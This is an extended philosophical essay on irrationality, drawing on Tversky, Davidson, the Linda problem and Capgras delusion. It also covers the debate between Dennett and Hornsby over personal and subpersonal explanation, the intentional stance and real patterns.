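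Tversky doubted that the students were irrational. Comparing gambles one feature at a time saves effort and usually works well, and he had designed his gambles to catch out people who compared them this way. He added that Davidson, with J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, had discussed essentially the same shortcut in 1955.

But choosing a gamble more than half the time may not show a stable preference for it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student whose adviser picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. It turns out that she always picks whichever is closer to where she has just been teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day. Anna could be like this too:

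| Day | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | tea | cocoa | coffee |
| Tuesday | cocoa | coffee | tea |
| Wednesday | coffee | tea | cocoa |

She prefers tea to cocoa on two days out of three, cocoa to coffee on two, and coffee to tea on two, but her preferences are not circular on any single day.

Changing preferences can't explain every pattern of choices. Any single ranking of the drinks can agree with at most two of Anna's three choices. So if she always has some ranking, the proportions of the time she makes each choice can't add up to more than 2. The adviser's proportions add up to exactly 2. For the student with the 85 per cent figures, the worst case among the gambles worth $5.00, $4.50 and $4.00 is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15. This is over the limit, but with only twenty choices for each pair, chance could easily produce an excess that large.

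Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's results in 1985 with the correct statistics and found only one significant violation even of Tversky's own standard. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested their limit on 107 data sets from groups of people. Twelve exceeded it, four of them significantly, which is no more than we should expect by chance.

Their test can miss real cycles, though. If Anna's preferences cycled in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest, she would choose each drink in every pair equally often and pass easily. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to produce cycles. After considering explanations that combined chance with consistent preferences, they still found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice. So some people probably have circular preferences,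 but Tversky's experiment is weaker evidence for this than it once seemed.

### Acting against one's own judgement

For Davidson, the puzzling kind of irrationality is a conflict among a person's own attitudes and principles. We can easily explain why someone climbs Everest without oxygen if he has thought about the danger and still wants to, even though many people would call the climb irrational.

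Even a silly mistake needn't be irrational in this sense. Davidson once walked into his neighbour's house in Princeton, thinking it was his own, and accepted a drink from the neighbour's wife. He assumed that his wife had moved the furniture and even bought more, until he noticed that the room was a mirror image of his. His belief that he was at home wasn't irrational. But by his own standards, he should have questioned it much sooner, instead of inventing stranger and stranger explanations for what he saw.

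In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982), Davidson takes an example from Freud. A man trips on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip on it. On the tram home, he realises that it may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns the branch to the path. Apart from tripping, he does everything for a reason. Now suppose he goes back even though he thinks that, all things considered, the danger isn't worth the time and trouble. Philosophers call this weakness of will, or akrasia.

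According to Plato, Socrates thought that nobody knowingly does what he thinks is worse, so the man must be ignorant of something. Another view is that a passion overpowers the will, as when Medea begs her own hand not to kill her children. Davidson rejects both as accounts of the ordinary case. The man knows what he is doing and does it intentionally, to remove a danger.

Most of us have reasons on both sides most of the time, so that alone doesn't make him irrational. He judges that his reasons as a whole favour going home, then decides to go back. This decision doesn't strictly contradict his judgement, but it conflicts with a principle he accepts, that one should act on one's best judgement of everything relevant. Davidson calls this the principle of continence. So we need to explain why he didn't act on that principle.

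Davidson answers that the man's desire to move the branch affected what he did in two ways. It first counted as a reason for going back, but he decided that other reasons outweighed it. Then it made him ignore the principle that he should act on that decision, though it gave him no reason to think the principle mistaken.

Anna goes out for coffee after resolving to give it up, even though she thinks she is making a mistake. We can explain her behaviour in the same way. Her desire for coffee gives her a reason to go to the café. It also leads her to disregard her judgement that she should stay at home, though it gives her no reason to think that she needn't act on her judgements.

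Wishful thinking is simpler. If a young man believes he has shapely calves only because he would like to have them, his wish causes his belief without being evidence for it. In both cases, Davidson says, a mental cause is not a reason for what it causes.

This makes irrationality hard to explain. If we describe the cause of the young man's belief only as an event in his brain, we leave out what makes the belief irrational, because an event described that way can't be a good or bad reason for anything. But if we describe the cause as a wish, our usual kind of explanation requires the wish to be a reason for the belief, which it isn't.

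### The divided mind

Davidson noticed that one person's desire often causes another person's desire without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, you may come in because you want to see it. My desire caused yours, but you may not know about mine. He suggested that something similar happens within a single mind, which we should think of as divided into parts, each with fairly consistent beliefs and desires. An attitude in one part can then cause an attitude in another without being a reason for it.

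The parts of the mind overlap a great deal. The man in the park has already weighed the danger from the branch against the trouble of going back, so his desire to move it can't belong only to some unruly part of his mind. "Deception and Division" applies the idea to self-deception. In Davidson's example, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and his instructor is discouraging, but Carlos knows the examiner and trusts his own charm. He realises that the evidence as a whole suggests he will fail. Because this is painful to think about, he dwells on the hopeful signs until he believes he will pass.

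Carlos still knows that he has better evidence for failure, and this knowledge keeps him trying not to think about it. According to Davidson, he has walled off the principle that one should believe what all one's evidence supports. In the most extreme cases, a person believes both something and its opposite. Davidson thinks this is possible as long as she doesn't put the two beliefs together. He says nobody could believe an obvious contradiction while seeing that it is one.

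The division therefore lets us describe Carlos without contradicting ourselves. We can say that he believes he will pass and believes he will fail, and still deny that he believes he will both pass and fail. It also lets us explain his optimism by his fear of failing, without treating that fear as evidence that he will pass.

Critics have complained that philosophers who divide the mind treat its parts as little people. Irving Thalberg pointed out that in some of Freud's explanations, one part of the mind has to protect itself from its own thoughts. Sartre worried that if the mind were divided, we could no longer hold the whole person responsible for what she did. Davidson replies that the parts he describes are groups of attitudes, not agents. He draws a boundary between them only where one attitude causes another without being a reason for it.

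This reply avoids the little people, but it makes the division look less like an explanation. Carlos is said to keep his beliefs apart because there is a boundary between them, yet the evidence given for the boundary is that he doesn't put them together. Davidson calls such boundaries "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality, and admits that we would still want to know how the division arose and why it led to this action. We would also want to know why Anna gave in to coffee today and not yesterday.

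Other philosophers have tried to explain self-deception without the conflict. David Pears thought that a self-deceiver must forget or hide from himself how he came by his belief, and Kent Bach thought that he can't go on believing that the evidence is against him. Either view would make Carlos's state of mind easier to understand but, Davidson thinks, less irrational. If Carlos had really forgotten the bad signs, he would have succeeded in deceiving himself, and there might be nothing wrong with what he now believed.

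A mental cause that isn't a reason doesn't always make someone irrational. Someone might remember a name by humming a tune, though the tune is no reason to think the name is right. Someone who dislikes her own craving for cigarettes may try to get rid of it. Her reasons come from her other values rather than from the craving itself, and we usually admire her for it. So Davidson has described a feature that many cases of irrationality share, but he hasn't provided a test for irrationality.

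### Linda and the bank

Weak will and self-deception usually involve strong feelings, but people also break simple rules of reasoning when they have nothing at stake. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a single, outspoken and very bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked people how likely she was to be a bank teller now, and how likely she was to be both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

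Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. But Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85 per cent of people given only these two options said the feminist bank teller was more likely. In the main study, people ranked these statements among others about Linda, or ranked similar statements about Bill, a dull accountant who might play jazz. Even doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability ranked the combined description, on average, as more likely than its less plausible half.

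Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description fitted Linda. When they asked 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, 85 per cent ranked "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That ranking is a sensible answer about resemblance, and would be a mistake only if the question were about probability.

Perhaps people took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was a bank teller and *not* a feminist. If so, we misdescribed their beliefs, much as we may have misdescribed Anna's tea. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, cites a version in which each person saw only one of the two statements, among other statements about Linda. "Feminist bank teller" was still ranked as more probable on average (3.3 against 4.4, where lower means more probable), so the misreading is less likely to be the whole explanation. But since nobody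 compared the two statements, we can't conclude from this version that any one person held both judgements.

The form of the question makes a large difference. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of people gave the second group a higher figure, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group. Picturing a hundred men probably makes it easier to see that the first group includes the second.

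Charness and colleagues found in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* that people made the Linda mistake less often when they could earn a little money for a correct answer. They made it much less often when they could consult one another, particularly in groups of three. Many of the people who make the mistake can therefore apply the rule, and do so once someone draws their attention to it. We should expect this if they were departing from their own standards.

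### How much rationality people need

The American philosopher Stephen Stich drew a more radical conclusion from experiments like these. He argued that if people regularly reason badly, reasoning well can't be part of what it is to have beliefs. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he proposed that we can interpret people when they are sufficiently like us, and that such similarity has no special connection with rationality. We understand the answers about Linda so easily because we are tempted to make the same mistake.

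Stich is right that similarity helps. But Davidson never claimed that everyone reasons as the textbooks of logic and probability recommend, which the evidence does refute. He allowed for many kinds of "battiness", as long as there is a rational background. To say that someone has misjudged the probability that Linda is a bank teller, we have to assume that he knows what a bank is, remembers what he has just read, and wants to answer the question.

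The same flexibility makes Davidson's claim hard to test. Whatever mistakes psychologists discover, he can say that enough rationality remains in the background. He would accept this, since he didn't think it was an empirical question whether people with beliefs are broadly rational. But it means he can't use the claim to predict which mistakes people will make, or how often.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak tried to say how rational someone must be to have beliefs. On his view, she must make some of the sound inferences available to her and remove some of the inconsistencies among her beliefs, but she needn't, and couldn't, make or remove all of them. A table listing every combination of true and false for 138 unrelated beliefs would have 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak calculated that even an impossibly fast computer couldn't use this method to check the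 beliefs for consistency within the lifetime of the universe.

This explains why Anna may overlook a conflict between two beliefs without any special reason. It also fits Tversky's defence of the students who compared gambles one feature at a time. "Some" is vague, but any precise number would be arbitrary, because it matters which inferences a person misses. Anna could more easily overlook a thousand remote consequences of her belief that the café is open than fail to see that she might get a drink there.

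### Beliefs that evidence does not move

Some people with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative. They may keep this belief even while admitting that the supposed impostor looks exactly like the relative and knows things only the relative would know. This is a harder case for Davidson than the Linda problem, since pointing out the mistake doesn't change their minds.

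Suppose Anna says this about her brother. We should first check that she doesn't just mean he has become a stranger to her, and find out whether she has evidence that we lack. But if she means it literally and keeps saying it for months, we can't explain it as a slip.

Some philosophers conclude that delusions aren't beliefs, because people with Capgras delusion often don't act as we would expect if they believed what they say. Anna may never look for her missing brother or call the police, and she may go on making tea for the man she calls an impostor. Davidson's holism gives this conclusion some support, because the supposed belief has so little connection with what she does.

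Lisa Bortolotti, a philosopher of psychology, argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that many delusions are beliefs, and that they are irrational in the same ways as ordinary beliefs, though often to a greater degree. People cling to prejudices and superstitions against the evidence, hold them alongside conflicting beliefs, and often don't act on them, yet we still say that they believe them. She concludes that we can understand people's behaviour through their beliefs without finding those beliefs rational.

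This seems right about many cases. If Anna locks her bedroom door at night, refuses to tell the man family secrets and cries because she misses her brother, we explain all this much better by saying she believes he is an impostor. But this explanation works only because she still reasons well about impostors, locks and secrets.

We also don't have to find a reason for every delusion. One common proposal is that Capgras delusion begins when brain damage or illness stops a familiar face from producing the usual feeling of familiarity. That might explain why the thought of an impostor occurred to Anna. But most of us would dismiss the thought, so we would also need to explain why she doesn't. A neurologist may be able to help with both questions, but would first need to know that Anna thinks the man in her kitchen is an impostor, and we find that out by talking to her and watching what she does.

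## Explaining a person and explaining a person's parts: Dennett and Hornsby

A neurologist might explain why Anna's brother's face no longer feels familiar to her, while her friends can explain why she locks her bedroom door at night. In 1969 Dennett distinguished the personal level of explanation from the subpersonal, and denied that a complete neurology would replace explanations like her friends'. He later seemed to change his mind, but Hornsby thinks his original view was right.

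### Where explanations of a person stop

Suppose Anna picks up a cup that is too hot, feels a pain in her fingers and lets go. Dennett thought that once we have said that she was in pain, knew where it hurt and let go because of the pain, we have said all we can at the personal level, in the terms we use for people. If we ask her how she knew the pain was in her fingers, she can't point to any clue. To say more, we have to talk about nerve endings and signals to the brain, and none of these is in pain. Dennett wrote, in a passage that Hornsby quotes, that when we leave the personal level, "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter".

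Anna could hardly help letting go, but Dennett did not think this compulsion was the same as being necessitated by a causal law. If a reflex had opened her hand before she felt anything, a causal law would still have necessitated the movement, but the pain wouldn't have compelled her to do anything.

Dennett drew on Wittgenstein and on Gilbert Ryle, who taught him at Oxford. Both thought that philosophers often mistake a question about a person for a question about machinery inside her. If someone asks Anna how she moves her fingers, she can only say that she just can. A physiologist could say much more, but would be answering a different question.

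Many philosophers at the time identified pains and beliefs with states of the brain because they thought the only alternative was dualism, the view that the mind is non-physical. Dennett rejected both views. We can do something for a friend's sake without believing that sakes exist, and he thought we could talk about pains and beliefs in a similar way. If "Anna's pain" isn't the name of a thing, we don't have to ask which thing in her brain it is, or whether it is something non-physical.

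### The intentional stance

A couple of years later, Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. Suppose Anna is playing chess against a computer. She could take the physical stance and work out its next move from the voltages in its circuits. She could take the design stance and study its program, assuming that it runs as its designer intended. Or she could take the intentional stance and treat the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She would then assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out its best move. This is by far the quickest of the three, and Anna can do it without knowing anything about the program.

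The London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* explains that, for Dennett, we take the intentional stance all the time because it gives the right predictions and the other stances would not work as well. He sometimes extends it even to a thermostat, which we can say wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes it is colder, and therefore turns on the heating. Dennett adds that we can predict a chess computer in this way without taking seriously the claim that it really has beliefs and desires.

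In the 1970s Dennett began to take the same stance towards the parts of a person. To explain how Anna recognises a face, we might suppose that one subsystem finds the outlines in what she sees, another measures the distances between the features, and a third compares the measurements with stored ones. We describe each subsystem as though it were a little agent, or homunculus, with a job to do.

Critics said this explained one intelligent agent by others, which would need explaining in turn. According to Drayson's *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Dennett answered that the regress stops if each agent consists of a team of less intelligent ones. Eventually we reach jobs, such as reporting whether a signal is above a certain strength, that are so simple that we no longer need to ascribe mental states to whatever does them. Critics also objected that what is true of a whole need not be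 true of its parts. Water, for example, is wet, but hydrogen atoms aren't. Dennett replied that some parts of a person behave enough like a person for the description to be useful.

By 1978 Dennett was saying that theories of this kind try to explain the whole person's behaviour by the interaction of her subsystems. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that we change the subject when we turn to what goes on inside her.

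### Real patterns

If we can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, we may wonder whether Anna has beliefs or whether it is just useful to treat her as if she did. Dennett (1991) answered this in *Real Patterns* by proposing that a set of data contains a real pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item.

We can try this on Anna. Suppose we record whether she goes to the café on each of 1,000 mornings, writing 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't, which gives a list of 1,000 digits. If she goes every day except Monday, when the café is shut, and breaks this rule on only ten mornings, we can state the rule and list the exceptions instead. Ten binary digits are enough to pick out any one morning, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the exceptions take up 100 digits. If we can state the rule in fewer than 900 digits, our description is shorter than the list, and the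 pattern is real despite its exceptions.

Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on only if exactly three are. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps, although the rules don't mention gliders and no cell moves. If nothing gets in the glider's way, we can say at once that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along. Working this out cell by cell on a 200 by 200 grid would mean applying the rules 16 million times.

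Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way gliders are. Robert Nozick had objected that a sufficiently clever alien would have no use for them. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's reply. He imagined an alien who could calculate every physical cause in the neighbourhood, and argued that it would miss something real if it never took the higher stances. The alien could predict each of Anna's steps, and could calculate that she would have taken a different street if roadworks had closed her usual one. But it wouldn't see that both routes were ways of getting to the coffee.

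Dennett thinks some of the things we can define are more worth taking seriously than others. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It has the same metaphysical status as a centre of gravity, but only centres of gravity are useful in science. Dennett says they are real because they are "(somehow) good abstract objects".

That "somehow" has bothered his readers. Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, complains that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs are related to anything physical. Engel finds Davidson's notion of a pattern more realistic, though still not realistic enough. Millhouse (2021) also finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and suggests a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret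 a physical system as having the pattern. If a short computer program can do the translation, the pattern is really there. Under this test, we couldn't find Anna's beliefs in a bucket of water by inventing an enormous code that matched its ripples with her opinions.

A stricter test would still leave another difficulty. "Anna goes out every day except Monday" describes a real pattern, but it doesn't tell us why she goes. Dennett can answer that a description in terms of her beliefs covers more. If the café starts closing on Tuesdays instead, the rule about Mondays will fail, while "She goes when she thinks it's open" will still hold once she hears about the change. This is a good reason to prefer the second description, but Hornsby would say that it leaves out what we learn when we learn why Anna went.

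### What a reason makes understandable

For Hornsby, a reason explanation gives a normative account of what someone did. It makes the action understandable by showing what there was to be said for it from the agent's point of view. John McDowell, whom Drayson quotes, says these explanations make things intelligible by revealing them to be, or nearly to be, "as they rationally ought to be". He contrasts this with showing that something is an instance of how things generally happen. Because an action need only be nearly as it rationally ought to be, we can understand Anna when she goes out for coffee against her own better judgement.

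The answers about Linda show how much the two kinds of explanation can differ. A psychologist could predict with some confidence that most people will answer wrongly, but that wouldn't make their answer reasonable. In *Anomalousness in Action*, Hornsby (1999) makes the general point that when we see that someone believes one thing because it follows from two others, we aren't judging that two states in her head tend to produce a third.

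It may help to look at a case in which we *can* explain the same thing twice. If we heat the air in a sealed jar, the pressure rises, as the gas law says it should:

*pV* = *NkT*

Here *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the temperature above absolute zero and *k* a constant. The kinetic theory describes the same air as a crowd of molecules, each of mass *m*, bouncing off the walls. If *w* is the average of the squares of their speeds, the theory gives:

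*pV* = ⅓*Nmw*

Together, the two equations imply that ½*mw* = (3/2)*kT*. The temperature is therefore a measure of the molecules' average energy of motion. When we heat the air, the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. This explains in terms of molecules what we had already explained in terms of temperature.

Hornsby sees no prospect of a theory that does this for people. The gas and its molecules are a whole and its parts, but both explanations are impersonal, since a gas doesn't press harder for a reason. So the difference between the personal and subpersonal levels is not just that one is about wholes and the other about parts. If we describe only what goes on in Anna's nervous system, we lose the terms that made sense of her going out.

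A reductionist could reply that the theory of the brain would explain why Anna went, and that we would separately add our own comment that going was sensible. But this gives up our ordinary belief that Anna went *because* she saw some point in going, which makes her seeing the point part of the explanation. The reductionist would then have to say that her seeing the point is something in her brain. Hornsby's position depends on whether we can make sense of that claim, and the comparison with the gas illustrates her answer without proving it.

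### Two commitments

According to Hornsby, anyone who uses Dennett's original distinction is committed to thinking that personal-level explanations really do explain, and that subpersonal facts don't answer the questions those explanations answer.

She thinks the way philosophers write often leads them to give up the first commitment without noticing. They say "two beliefs produce a third" when they mean that someone drew a conclusion, or "pains result in avoidance reactions" when they mean that Anna dropped the cup because it hurt. They write about "the movement of an arm" as though the arm might have moved without anyone moving it. Once they have left the person out of the description, it seems natural to look for the explanation in her nerves and muscles, and they give up the second commitment too.

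This is a fair warning, but we can't tell from how someone writes whether beliefs are states that produce other states. Someone who writes this way may have an argument for it. Hornsby's own argument that we can't leave the person out is about what it takes to move a hand.

### Who moves the hand?

Descartes thought that the soul moves the pineal gland, in the middle of the brain, and that the gland then drives "animal spirits", a fine fluid, through the nerves into the muscles. Ryle objected that it would always be a mystery how anything non-physical could move matter. Hornsby thinks Descartes's account would still have had a problem if the soul had been physical.

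She asks what the soul wills when Anna moves her hand. It must will the hand to move, not the gland, since most people never think about their pineal glands. But the soul can move only the gland directly, and an agent who moves one thing in order to move another has to know how the first affects the second. Anna can turn on a light across the room because she knows the switch controls it. Nobody knows how the gland must move to lift a hand. So the soul seems to lift the hand by magic, like someone who bends spoons by thinking about them.

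Hornsby then replaces the soul with a piece of brain. If it moves the hand directly, it is baffling how it does so from some distance away. If it moves the hand indirectly, it needs to know how, and little pieces of brain don't know anything. She concludes that Descartes went wrong by leaving out Anna, the only thing that can move Anna's hand when Anna wants to move it.

Most physicalists will reply that they never thought a piece of brain moves a hand in the sense that Anna does. On their view, an event in her brain causes signals in her nerves, the signals cause her muscles to contract, and her hand rises. This takes no knowledge of how to raise a hand, just as a loose tile can break a window without any knowledge of how to do so. Only an agent needs such knowledge, and the agent here is Anna. Hornsby expects this reply and largely accepts it. But she says the comparison with Descartes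 still shows that we lose our understanding of action at the point where nothing in the account could be an agent.

So I don't think the dilemma refutes these physicalists. A physicalist who identifies Anna's trying to move her hand with an event in her brain need not say that this event is trying to do anything. The dilemma works against someone who treats a part of the brain as the real agent of a person's actions. But it doesn't refute the later Dennett, who treats subsystems as agents of a kind, because he can attribute a correspondingly simple kind of know-how to them.

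The physicalist still has to explain what makes the result something Anna does. Davidson despaired of explaining this for his climber. Hornsby can say why it is so hard, since on her view we are trying to identify what the climber does from an account that leaves him out. This gives her view some support, but a later attempt might succeed.

### Really believing and "as if" believing

Hornsby charges the later Dennett with abandoning both commitments. Dennett describes people, their subsystems and thermostats from the same stance, and says they all have beliefs in the same sense. But we say the thermostat has beliefs only because it is useful to say so, so in Hornsby's view Dennett can no longer take the personal level seriously. If it is only ever *as if* Anna believed something, then once we have explained why her parts make it seem so, nothing is left to explain. Dennett would then have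 given up the second commitment as well.

Hornsby would rather separate actual attributions from "as if" ones. When she types a full stop, her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter next, though it doesn't believe anything. The same is true of subsystems of the brain. A psychologist can usefully say that part of Anna's visual system "assumes" that light comes from above, but it only behaves as if it did. When we say that Anna believes the café is open, we mean it literally, and we draw on many other concepts that apply to people, few of which are useful for describing a thermostat. For example, we might call her belief hasty, or ask whether she is glad that the café is open.

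Dennett answers that the difference is one of degree. In "True Believers", he imagines improving the thermostat step by step. We give it an eye, so it can notice people huddling together and shivering, and an ear, so someone can tell it how cold it is. We teach it some geography and let it buy its own fuel. As its connections with the world multiply, its states become more specifically about the temperature of the room, and Dennett says there is no magic moment at which it starts to have real beliefs.

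Dennett may be right about this, but it doesn't follow that all beliefs are of the thermostat's kind. There is no exact moment at which a man losing his hair becomes bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. Hornsby needs a real difference between the clear cases, which doesn't require a sharp line between them. She also disagrees with Dennett in thinking that people differ in kind even from wasps, and she doesn't say much about what we should make of the creatures in between.

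Hornsby's charge that Dennett doesn't take the personal level seriously also seems too quick. If a person and a thermostat have beliefs in the same sense, one could conclude that both really have beliefs, though the thermostat's are very poor ones. Dennett says that the patterns he describes are real, and that we can't help seeing them in one another. Hornsby replies that when we see someone as a rational agent, we see more than a pattern that lets us predict her. I find this convincing about Anna, because we can argue with her about whether to go out, and our interest in her reasons doesn't end when we can predict what she will do. But Dennett could still be right that whatever makes this possible developed gradually.

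### What Dennett originally meant

Drayson thinks Hornsby has changed the distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels. On Drayson's account, Dennett introduced it to defend psychologists such as Deutsch and Attneave, who explained people's abilities by ascribing mental states to subsystems. He wanted to show that an explanation could be both subpersonal and psychological, and he left open how the two levels were related. McDowell and Hornsby then turned the distinction into a contrast between rational norms and natural laws, and restricted the personal level to reasons, although Dennett's first example of that level was pain.

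Some of this seems unfair to Hornsby. She says that we recognize people's capacity to feel pain and their capacity to act for reasons together. She also holds that explaining an action by reasons is one way of explaining it causally, so she doesn't contrast reasons with causes.

Dänzer (2023) points out in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* that in 1969 Dennett firmly rejected ascribing beliefs and inferences to subsystems. He accepted only that events in the nervous system could have content, and embraced homunculi later. So Hornsby is right that Dennett changed his mind about something important. But Dänzer agrees with Drayson that Dennett's distinction was probably neutral about whether the subpersonal level could explain the personal. Dennett had introduced it to ask how talk about minds is related to talk about brains, which would be odd if the distinction already contained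 the answer. He also never announced that he had changed its meaning.

Dänzer calls a version of the distinction "thick" if it has a disputed theory built into it, as Hornsby's does, and "thin" if it is neutral. In his thin version, a statement belongs to the personal level if anyone who understands it can tell that it is about a person's mental life or intentional actions, and to the subpersonal level if anyone who understands it can tell that it is about a person's parts or internal organisation. "Anna believes that the café is open" is personal, and "An internal state of Anna's represents the café as open and plays the role of a belief" is subpersonal. Philosophers who think that these two statements describe the same fact can still accept the distinction, because it isn't obvious that they describe the same fact. Dänzer accepts the slightly odd result that "Anna has torn a calf muscle"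 is subpersonal.

The thin version is better for stating the dispute, since people on both sides can use it, but it doesn't settle the dispute in Hornsby's favour. If she wants to say that no account of Anna's brain will ever explain why Anna went out, she has to argue for that rather than appeal to what Dennett meant in 1969.

### Work for the psychologist

Hornsby's view leaves psychology plenty to explain. We take it for granted that Anna can move her arm, recognise faces, do sums and understand what people say. Psychologists can reasonably ask how she can do these things and what about her brain makes them possible. Hornsby thinks personal-level explanations are bound to stop before they answer these questions.

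McDowell describes the division of labour by distinguishing what *enables* a mental fact from what *constitutes* it. When Anna sees that the café's lights are on, cells in her retina respond to differences in brightness, and her brain works out where the edges of things are. She couldn't see the lights without these processes, but McDowell doesn't think her seeing them consists in these processes. He makes a similar point about frogs. We can talk about what a frog's eye tells its brain and about what the eye tells the frog, and the two metaphors don't compete. The eye tells the frog about flies, while the brain receives only signals from the eye.

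McDowell's distinction between what enables something and what constitutes it is easy to apply to Anna's singing, since she needs oxygen to sing but oxygen is no part of what singing is. It is harder to apply to the brain. Someone who identifies seeing with a process in the visual system will say that the process constitutes seeing, just as the motion of the molecules constitutes the heat of the air in the jar. The distinction clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but we still need the argument about rational intelligibility to decide between them.

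Research on vision and language shows that much of what the brain does is unlike believing. Drayson discusses the vision scientist David Marr, who proposed that the visual system uses differences in light intensity to find surfaces and edges, and Noam Chomsky, who argued that children couldn't learn to speak without stored information about grammar. The philosopher Stephen Stich called the brain states involved "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief. Anna can't report what these states contain or use it as a premise in her reasoning. If she believes that the café shuts at six, she can combine this with almost anything else she believes, but she can't do that with her visual system's measurements of light. This fits Hornsby's claim that we ascribe beliefs to such systems only in an "as if" sense.

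She also warns against assuming that subsystems must be simpler than people. Parts of the visual system do in microseconds what would take a person years without a computer. They can be this sophisticated without being anything like agents, so a psychologist need not always describe them from the intentional stance.

Hornsby's view gives psychologists more freedom, because it doesn't require subpersonal facts to mirror what we say about people's thoughts. Anyone who can think that the café is open and the bank is shut can also think that the bank is open and the café is shut. If events in the brain had to explain this ability by mirroring it, we might expect the brain to contain separate symbols for "café", "bank", "open" and "shut", which it rearranges as a computer program would. Some philosophers have argued that it does. On Hornsby's view, the brain could instead be a network of simple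 connected units with no such symbols, and discovering this would give us no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

### How Hornsby departs from Davidson

Hornsby agrees with Davidson that if Anna had two reasons to go out and acted on one, the "because" that picks out that reason is causal. She also agrees that norms govern our attributions of belief and desire, and that this keeps such concepts out of strict laws. But she denies that Anna's reasons are events that cause another event, her walk, in accordance with a physical law. She therefore rejects Davidson's argument that mental events are physical events.

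Hornsby distinguishes two claims that Davidson treats as going together. The first is that explaining an action by a reason is a kind of causal explanation. The second is that reasons are causes, so that for every such explanation there is some truth of the form "this event caused that one". Davidson's argument for monism needs truths of this form, because only events can be related as cause and effect under a strict law. She thinks that his argument about "because" supports only the first claim.

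In Hornsby's example, Mary and Jane both deliberately fail to answer a question. Both think the question is stupid and would like stupid questions to go unanswered. Mary keeps quiet for that reason, but Jane keeps quiet because Jack is in the room, and she never joins in when he is there. The two women differ causally, yet there may be no event that is Mary's not answering, and so nothing for her reason to have caused.

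Explanations can also cite a belief that a person lacks. We might say that Anna didn't wait in for the courier because she didn't know he was coming. This is a good causal explanation, but it is hard to see how her not knowing could be an event that falls under a law of physics. In ordinary cases, we have to mention both a belief and a desire. Hornsby asks whether each of them caused the action, or whether a further thing, the belief-and-desire, did. When Anna turns on a light, she also flips a switch and moves a finger, and we would explain each of these by a different belief. If we insisted on naming a single cause of her action, it would have to include all those beliefs.

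Davidson can partly answer Hornsby, because his argument requires only that some mental events have physical effects, not that every reason explanation mention an event. Anna's remembering that the café was open is the kind of event he needs. I think Hornsby has shown that the argument covers less than it appears to, but she hasn't shown that it can never apply. The argument might establish that Anna's remembering was an event in her brain, but it wouldn't follow that her wanting coffee was one, or that we had picked out a physical cause by citing her reason.

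Hornsby is also suspicious of Davidson's premise that wherever there is causation there is a strict law. If we don't assume this, we can accept that Anna's wanting coffee made a difference to what she did without supposing that the difference must be describable in the terms of physics. A separate problem is whether her wanting coffee could still make a difference if what she did had a complete physical cause.

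Hornsby is still not a dualist. She thinks that people are entirely physical beings, and that the same being who weighs nine stone also wants coffee. Davidson says that each mental event has a physical description, whereas she says that each *person* has both mental and physical properties. Her monism is more modest, and she gives up Davidson's explanation of how the mental and the physical fit together. The choice between these views would not change how we investigate why Anna went out, since we would still ask whether she would have gone if her landlord had cancelled.

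### A mind without levels

Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, argues that there is no personal level. His claim allows for beliefs and desires, which he expects may well appear in the best scientific models of behaviour, alongside reflexes, habits and many other processes. He calls the result a "flattened" mind, in which a person's states don't form a separate level.

He lists twelve features that philosophers have used to identify the personal level, including being conscious, belonging to the whole person and making actions rational. He points out that a list of contrasts doesn't establish two levels, since statues and train cars also differ in many ways. It is also unclear whether the features go together. A pain is conscious but doesn't make anything rational by itself, while Anna's belief that the café has a door can help make her actions rational even if she never consciously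 thinks about it.

Rupert objects most to the way philosophers use the distinction to dismiss evidence. His example is a dispute about perception. Suppose Anna sees a waterfall, and on another occasion hallucinates one. Some philosophers say that she has the same kind of experience both times. Lisa Miracchi denies this, although she allows that the same processes in the visual system might occur in both cases. She says these processes are merely subpersonal, so they don't show that the two experiences have anything mental in common. Rupert asks why we should treat the best science of vision as irrelevant to what seeing is.

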